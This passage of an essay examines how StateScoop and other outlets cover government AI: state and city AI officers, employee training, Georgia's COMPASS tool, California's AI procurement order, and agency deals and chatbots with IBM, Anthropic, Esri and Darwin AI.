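Georgia has had an AI officer for longer. In StateScoop's *Georgia's new AI officer plans to publish playbook by year's end*, apparently from late 2023, Nikhil Deshpande said he wanted to publish AI guidelines "sooner rather than later". The state CIO had asked him to add AI to his work as chief digital officer. Georgia's AI news page lists a roadmap and governance framework in February 2025 and the generative AI guidelines that August. If these documents were the playbook, it was more than a year late, although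 Georgia may have issued an earlier version under another name.

StateScoop continued to cover Georgia, including the state's plans for a generative AI summit in 2024. Its *Nikhil Deshpande* page also lists later stories on making the state's websites accessible to people with disabilities, which is another of Deshpande's responsibilities. Neither the summit coverage nor the accessibility stories answer the questions raised by the playbook story, which were whether he would deliver the guidelines on time and whether agencies would use them.

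Such follow-up is more important in New York because the state named its second chief AI officer less than a year after its first. Readers need to know what the first officer finished and what the second must start again. When the state appointed Shreya Amin as its first chief AI officer in March 2025, StateScoop's article also covered Empire AI, a supercomputing consortium that had just received $165 million on top of an earlier $400 million. That money supports university research, so it doesn't show how much Amin had to spend on state agencies.

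The City of Seattle released a generative AI policy in April 2023 and fully implemented it that October. More than two years later, it hired Lisa Qian, a former data scientist at LinkedIn and Airbnb, as its first AI officer. In *Seattle hires its first-ever artificial intelligence officer* (2025), KNKX, a local public radio station, used the job description to explain that Qian would work across all 39 city departments, report to the IT director and advise the mayor and City Council. Job descriptions are often public, so reporters can use them to describe an officer's powers even when officials don't return calls.

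Cities can also manage AI without appointing a chief AI officer. According to the National League of Cities' *As AI Spreads Through City Hall, Chief AI Officers Emerge* (2026), some have given the work to existing technology or data staff, and others have relied on temporary fellowships and working groups. A count of chief AI officers would miss these cities.

Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers* (2025) used Oklahoma's hiring of Phan to examine the job itself, and concluded that its first holders were still defining it. Almost a year later, about three-quarters of respondents to NASCIO's survey said they were the first to hold their role as defined, which supports that conclusion. Route Fifty's approach is more useful to a CIO deciding whether to create such a post, because one person's career history is little help with that decision. StateScoop did report a comparison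 of this kind in its NASCIO story, but the comparison was made by NASCIO.

### Training government staff

Governments use training to teach employees to follow their AI policies, and Fox-Sowell's November story gave three examples. Washington, D.C., made AI training mandatory for all employees and contractors in February 2026, covering prompt writing, responsible innovation and deepfake recognition. In April, New York State extended its training resources to its whole workforce of more than 100,000 after a pilot in eight agencies. San José, California, has trained more than 1,000 city employees since 2024.

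San José's figure is the number of people trained, while New York's is the number who could take the training. If only a tenth of New York's workforce finished it, that would still be ten times as many people as in San José, but most state employees would remain untrained. Completion figures would show how many of them finished.

San José's program is also more ambitious because employees learn to build tools for their own work. One tool they made checks whether emergency vehicles carry the right equipment, and another finds missing information in contractors' submissions and drafts replies. An employee who knows the job can often spot a problem that a central technology office would miss. But each tool needs an owner to keep it working after its maker changes jobs. If the vehicle checker misses an empty oxygen tank, a crew might find out only when a patient needs it. Fox-Sowell described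 what the tools do, but a city considering a similar program would also want to know how often they are wrong and how much time they save.

### Using AI to update AI policies

Fox-Sowell's December story covers COMPASS, a system that Aspen Policy Academy fellows worked on with the Georgia Technology Authority to help the state update its AI policies after adopting them. The fellows collected AI policies and guidance from other states and from organizations such as NIST. The system uses AI to compare these with Georgia's policies and suggest changes. Each suggestion must come with a source that staff can check, and employees decide what to do with it. The fellows recommend a review at least twice a year and after events such as a new law or an AI-related incident.

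COMPASS proposed 36 updates for Georgia, and 12 went forward for staff review. One gap the fellows found was that the state's definition of AI did not adequately cover agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. An employee who wanted an agent to file documents or send emails might not have known whether the state's rules applied. Other states may well have the same gap, since NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) described them as only starting to consider agents.

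The numbers are weak evidence that the system works. StateScoop did not report why the other 24 suggestions went no further. They could have been wrong, repetitive or less urgent, and each reason would mean something different for a state that wanted to use COMPASS. The figures also don't show what the system missed. A fairer test would have policy staff review the same documents without it, then compare the two lists and the hours each took.

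Comparing Georgia's policies with other states' is a good way to find rules that Georgia lacks, but it can't easily reveal a problem that every state has overlooked. It might also lead a state to keep adding rules when it should remove some old ones.

Fox-Sowell interviewed three of the Aspen fellows for the story but quoted no one from Georgia's government, whose staff could say whether the 12 suggestions were good and whether the state has adopted them. The fellows have published the code and data on GitHub, so another state's technology office can try the system on its own policies before relying on the fellows' account.

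## Reporting on AI purchases and tools in use

A state that buys AI can ask bidders how they tested a product for bias, limit what the winning company does with residents' data, and cancel the contract if the company breaks the terms. Procurement, the process by which a government chooses suppliers and sets contract terms, is therefore a form of AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls it "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in government.

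Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them. They don't affect a landlord's tenant-screening software unless its maker also sells to the state and decides that one version for all customers is cheaper than two. A large state can influence products this way more than a small one can. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary, argues that AI companies can't afford to give up California's business and will have to accept its terms.

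State purchasing rules, like child safety laws, have limited protection from the federal campaign against state AI laws. The White House's December 2025 order exempts them only from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft, and Congress need not follow that draft. The Justice Department could still try to challenge a purchasing rule, and a federal agency could try to count one against a state's grant application. Either might struggle, because the order's sections on lawsuits and funding concern state AI "laws", a term the order does not define, and a contract clause is not obviously a law.

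### California's order on AI suppliers

The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued on March 30, gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance and discrimination.

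Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) notes that these safeguards would go into contracts instead of becoming legal duties for everyone. The order did not change the contracts right away but asked for recommendations on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting, which is why Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest".

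The proposed test is also fairly lenient. A company that sells software for screening job applicants could say that it compares error rates across racial groups without disclosing the rates, unless the final certification requires them.

StateScoop's *California tightens AI vendor oversight through executive order* (2026) made the order sound stronger, reporting that it "requires" companies seeking contracts to demonstrate how they reduce these risks. It also reported that the Government Operations Agency and the Department of Technology would develop the certifications, but the order gave that job to General Services and the Department of Technology. Government Operations' separate task was to recommend ways to avoid contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. StateScoop also referred to statewide standards for watermarking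 AI-generated content, where the order's term was "best practice guidance."

A supplier who read this in April might have started preparing certifications that did not exist yet. StateScoop didn't mention that California already had AI paperwork for bidders. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) is a form on which bidders state whether they or their subcontractors will use or offer generative AI. In *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements*, Egan and Nanjo (2025) list sections on generative AI in the state's standard terms for goods, cloud services and other technology.

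StateScoop quoted only Newsom. It also left out the part of the order that Bloomberg Government's commentary presented as most important. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, a supply-chain risk after it refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. Newsom ordered the state's chief information security officer to review "any new designations" of this kind. If the officer finds one improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the company. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the provision covers Anthropic's existing label.

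California does not appear to have published the recommendations due on July 28. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom's September order on AI safety, mentions the March order in its preamble but adds nothing on purchasing. StateScoop could ask General Services whether it met the deadline.

### Agreements with IBM and Anthropic

Purchase announcements often highlight savings. StateScoop's *New York tech office signs agreement with IBM for AI, cloud services* reported that a deal covering several state agencies would save taxpayers $6 million over three years. MeriTalk (2026), another government technology outlet, dates the announcement to August 13.

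StateScoop did not report the price or what the state had compared it with. Suppose an agency pays $8 million for IBM software. It has saved $2 million if it had planned to spend $10 million, but it is spending an extra $8 million if it had planned to buy nothing.

StateScoop's two stories on New York's purchases also differ on a larger figure. The IBM story reports that 14 agreements produced $58 million in *annual* savings, while *New York's IT office partners with AWS for cloud and AI services* reports that the state's purchasing strategy had saved $58 million *so far*. Annual savings of $58 million would total $174 million over three years. MeriTalk's *New York ITS Announces AWS Enterprise Cloud Services Agreement* at least noted that the state's press release did not give the value of the Amazon deal. StateScoop could have added the same sentence to both of its stories.

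California's deal for Claude has a similar problem. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* (2026) reported a 50% discount for state agencies and local governments, but not the full price or how long the discount lasts. If the discount ends, a city's bill could double. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026) specifies that the discount is per user and comes with free training.

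More detail may have been available. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process for GenAI* explains that agencies buy office AI tools through contracts that the state has already negotiated and posts on its purchasing website.

StateScoop also left out some of the more useful details in the governor's announcement. The Department of Motor Vehicles was using Claude to improve customer service and cut waiting times, and the state's Medicaid agency was using it for internal work. Every state has similar offices, and their managers would probably care more about these examples than about Newsom's quote. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) mentioned the federal supply-chain label at the top. StateScoop did not mention the label, though another state would want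 to consider it before signing a similar deal.

### California's own assistants

StateScoop did better with Poppy, an assistant that California built for state employees. For *Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant*, it interviewed two Department of Technology officials, who said more than 2,600 people in 66 departments were using the pilot version. They also described complaints that Poppy could not do things outside the state's own systems, and one said many people were asking it questions better suited to a search engine. Knowing about these mild problems helps anyone planning a similar tool, and a press release might well have omitted them.

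The story was less clear about what Poppy is. StateScoop repeated officials' assurance that questions and documents never leave the state's trusted environment, but did not name the AI models involved. GovTech's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes Poppy as 10 popular models on one platform. AI companies often run their models in their own or a cloud provider's data centers, so StateScoop could usefully have asked where these models run and who can see the data. StateScoop was correct that the pilot cost departments nothing, but it still had to be paid for. GovTech also reported that the technology department had asked the Legislature for $1 million to expand Poppy.

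The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) announced that the tool had become available statewide on July 1.

AskCA, an assistant for the public, came out of Newsom's March order, which gave agencies 120 days to develop a pilot service that would organize government help around life events such as finding a job. StateScoop's March story presented this plan as separate from the order. StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services* (2026) covered the prototype's introduction on September 9 but did not mention the order, so readers could not tell that the announcement came six weeks after the deadline. The state may have had a working version earlier.

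StateScoop reported that AskCA uses Claude and that state experts help check its answers, but not how well it works. *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA* (California Governor's Office, 2026) lists about 250 early testers, more than half of them wildfire survivors or people leading the recovery. It also names Stanford's RegLab and the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response as helping to measure performance. A reporter could have asked either organization for test results and a comment, since Newsom was the only person StateScoop quoted. Fox-Sowell ended by asking whether AskCA can connect people with services in addition to finding information about those services, which is a good question for a later story.

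### Chatbots linked to maps

*Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) gives more detail on how the tools work. Maricopa County, Arizona, has a public chatbot called Mari that combines IBM's conversational software with Esri's mapping tools. When a resident asks for the nearest park, for example, Mari turns the resident's address into a point on a map, measures the distance to each park in the county's data and lists the closest.

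The county tested 11,000 prompts before launching Mari in June 2026. Quinlan did not report how many answers were right, which is what another county would most want to know. At 99% accuracy, 110 answers would have been wrong, and at 90%, 1,100. The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. An error about a husky at the animal shelter wastes a resident's trip, but an error about a flood zone might lead someone to buy the wrong house.

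Quinlan reported that Mari averages 706 users a month, which is very few for a county of more than four million people. She also found that the county keeps conversations for about 13 months and that only designated staff can read them. A privacy officer elsewhere could use those details when writing rules for a similar chatbot.

Quinlan's account of DC Compass, a similar tool for Washington, D.C.'s public data, doesn't explain why the city still considers it a beta, or test version, after approving it for "full production" in March. She interviewed officials in both places, but no residents, outside experts or critics.

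### Georgia's deal with Darwin AI

Government Technology's coverage has many of the same gaps. *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI 'Guardrails' With Darwin* (Rueter, 2026) reported on June 8 that the state would work with Darwin AI, a startup whose software helps governments see where their agencies use AI and apply their policies to it. The article doesn't give the price, the contract terms or how Georgia chose the company, and neither does the Darwin AI announcement it was based on, *Georgia Lays the Foundation for Responsible AI in State Government* (2026).

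Rueter got answers from an official by email, and reported how Georgia would judge the project's success and that Darwin had $15 million in funding. That is more reporting than StateScoop did for its IBM story. But how Georgia selected Darwin was an obvious thing to ask about. The state had picked 20 qualified AI contractors through a procurement in 2024, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *All in favor, say "AI"* (2025). If Darwin was one of them, it had already been through a competition. If not, readers might want to know why Georgia went outside its own list. GovTech has also carried a sponsored article promoting Darwin, so StateScoop is not the only outlet with a possible conflict between advertising and news.

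The table shows what each story told readers about the deal or tool. The last row is Rueter's story, and the others are StateScoop's.

| Deal or tool | Price | Contract terms | Method of selection | Test results | Anyone besides government and supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in New York | Projected savings only | No | No | No | No |
| Claude in California | Half of an unstated price | Local governments get the same offer | No | No | No |
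| AskCA | No | No | No | No | No |
| Poppy | Free to departments in pilot | No | State built it, suppliers not named | User feedback only | No |
| Mari and DC Compass | No | No | No | Number of test prompts, no accuracy | No |
| Darwin AI in Georgia | No | No | No | No | No |

### Disputed systems and the use of short stories

StateScoop seems to have published few stories about government AI that failed, ran over budget or drew public complaints, though there may be more that are hard to find. One is its report on the backlash against Flock's license plate readers. Another is *Chatbot snapshot* (2024), in which Quinlan covered New York City's business chatbot after journalists and advocacy groups found it giving wrong answers about housing and workers' rights. She included Mayor Eric Adams's defense of the chatbot and noted that the city's technology office had declined to comment.

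That article is better than most of the 2026 stories in other ways, too. Quinlan interviewed an outside expert, Kirsten Wyatt of Georgetown University's Beeck Center, who warned that governments might expect too much of chatbots. StateScoop also tried some of the bots itself. Texas's bot passed a question about food benefits to a human, who gave directions to the right information. When asked how to renew a driver's license, Illinois's bot replied with a fact about the state's driver services department and a link for renewals. These tests took little time and gave readers information that the states' announcements probably would not have. But Quinlan repeated a Georgia official's claim that the labor department's chatbot was accurate 97% of the time without explaining how the department had measured accuracy.

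Other newsrooms have examined New York State's AI use more closely than StateScoop has. On July 30, Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had publicly disclosed AI uses that could directly affect the public. Two weeks later, StateScoop covered the IBM deal without asking whether the state could track the new tools.

Short stories about new tools are still useful to the officials who read StateScoop. A CIO who wants a chatbot can use the AskCA story to find several governments that already have one. One is Nebraska, where a pilot at the motor vehicle agency sent more than 3,400 people to online services and cut calls by 20% in some areas. The Claude story mentions that Maryland signed a similar deal the year before. An official can ask colleagues there about the price and the problems, and may get franker answers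 than a reporter would. Short stories also let StateScoop, which has three people covering the whole country, include many more governments than long investigations would. But a state that drops a chatbot is unlikely to send out a press release, so officials who rely on these stories will hear about far more launches than cancellations.
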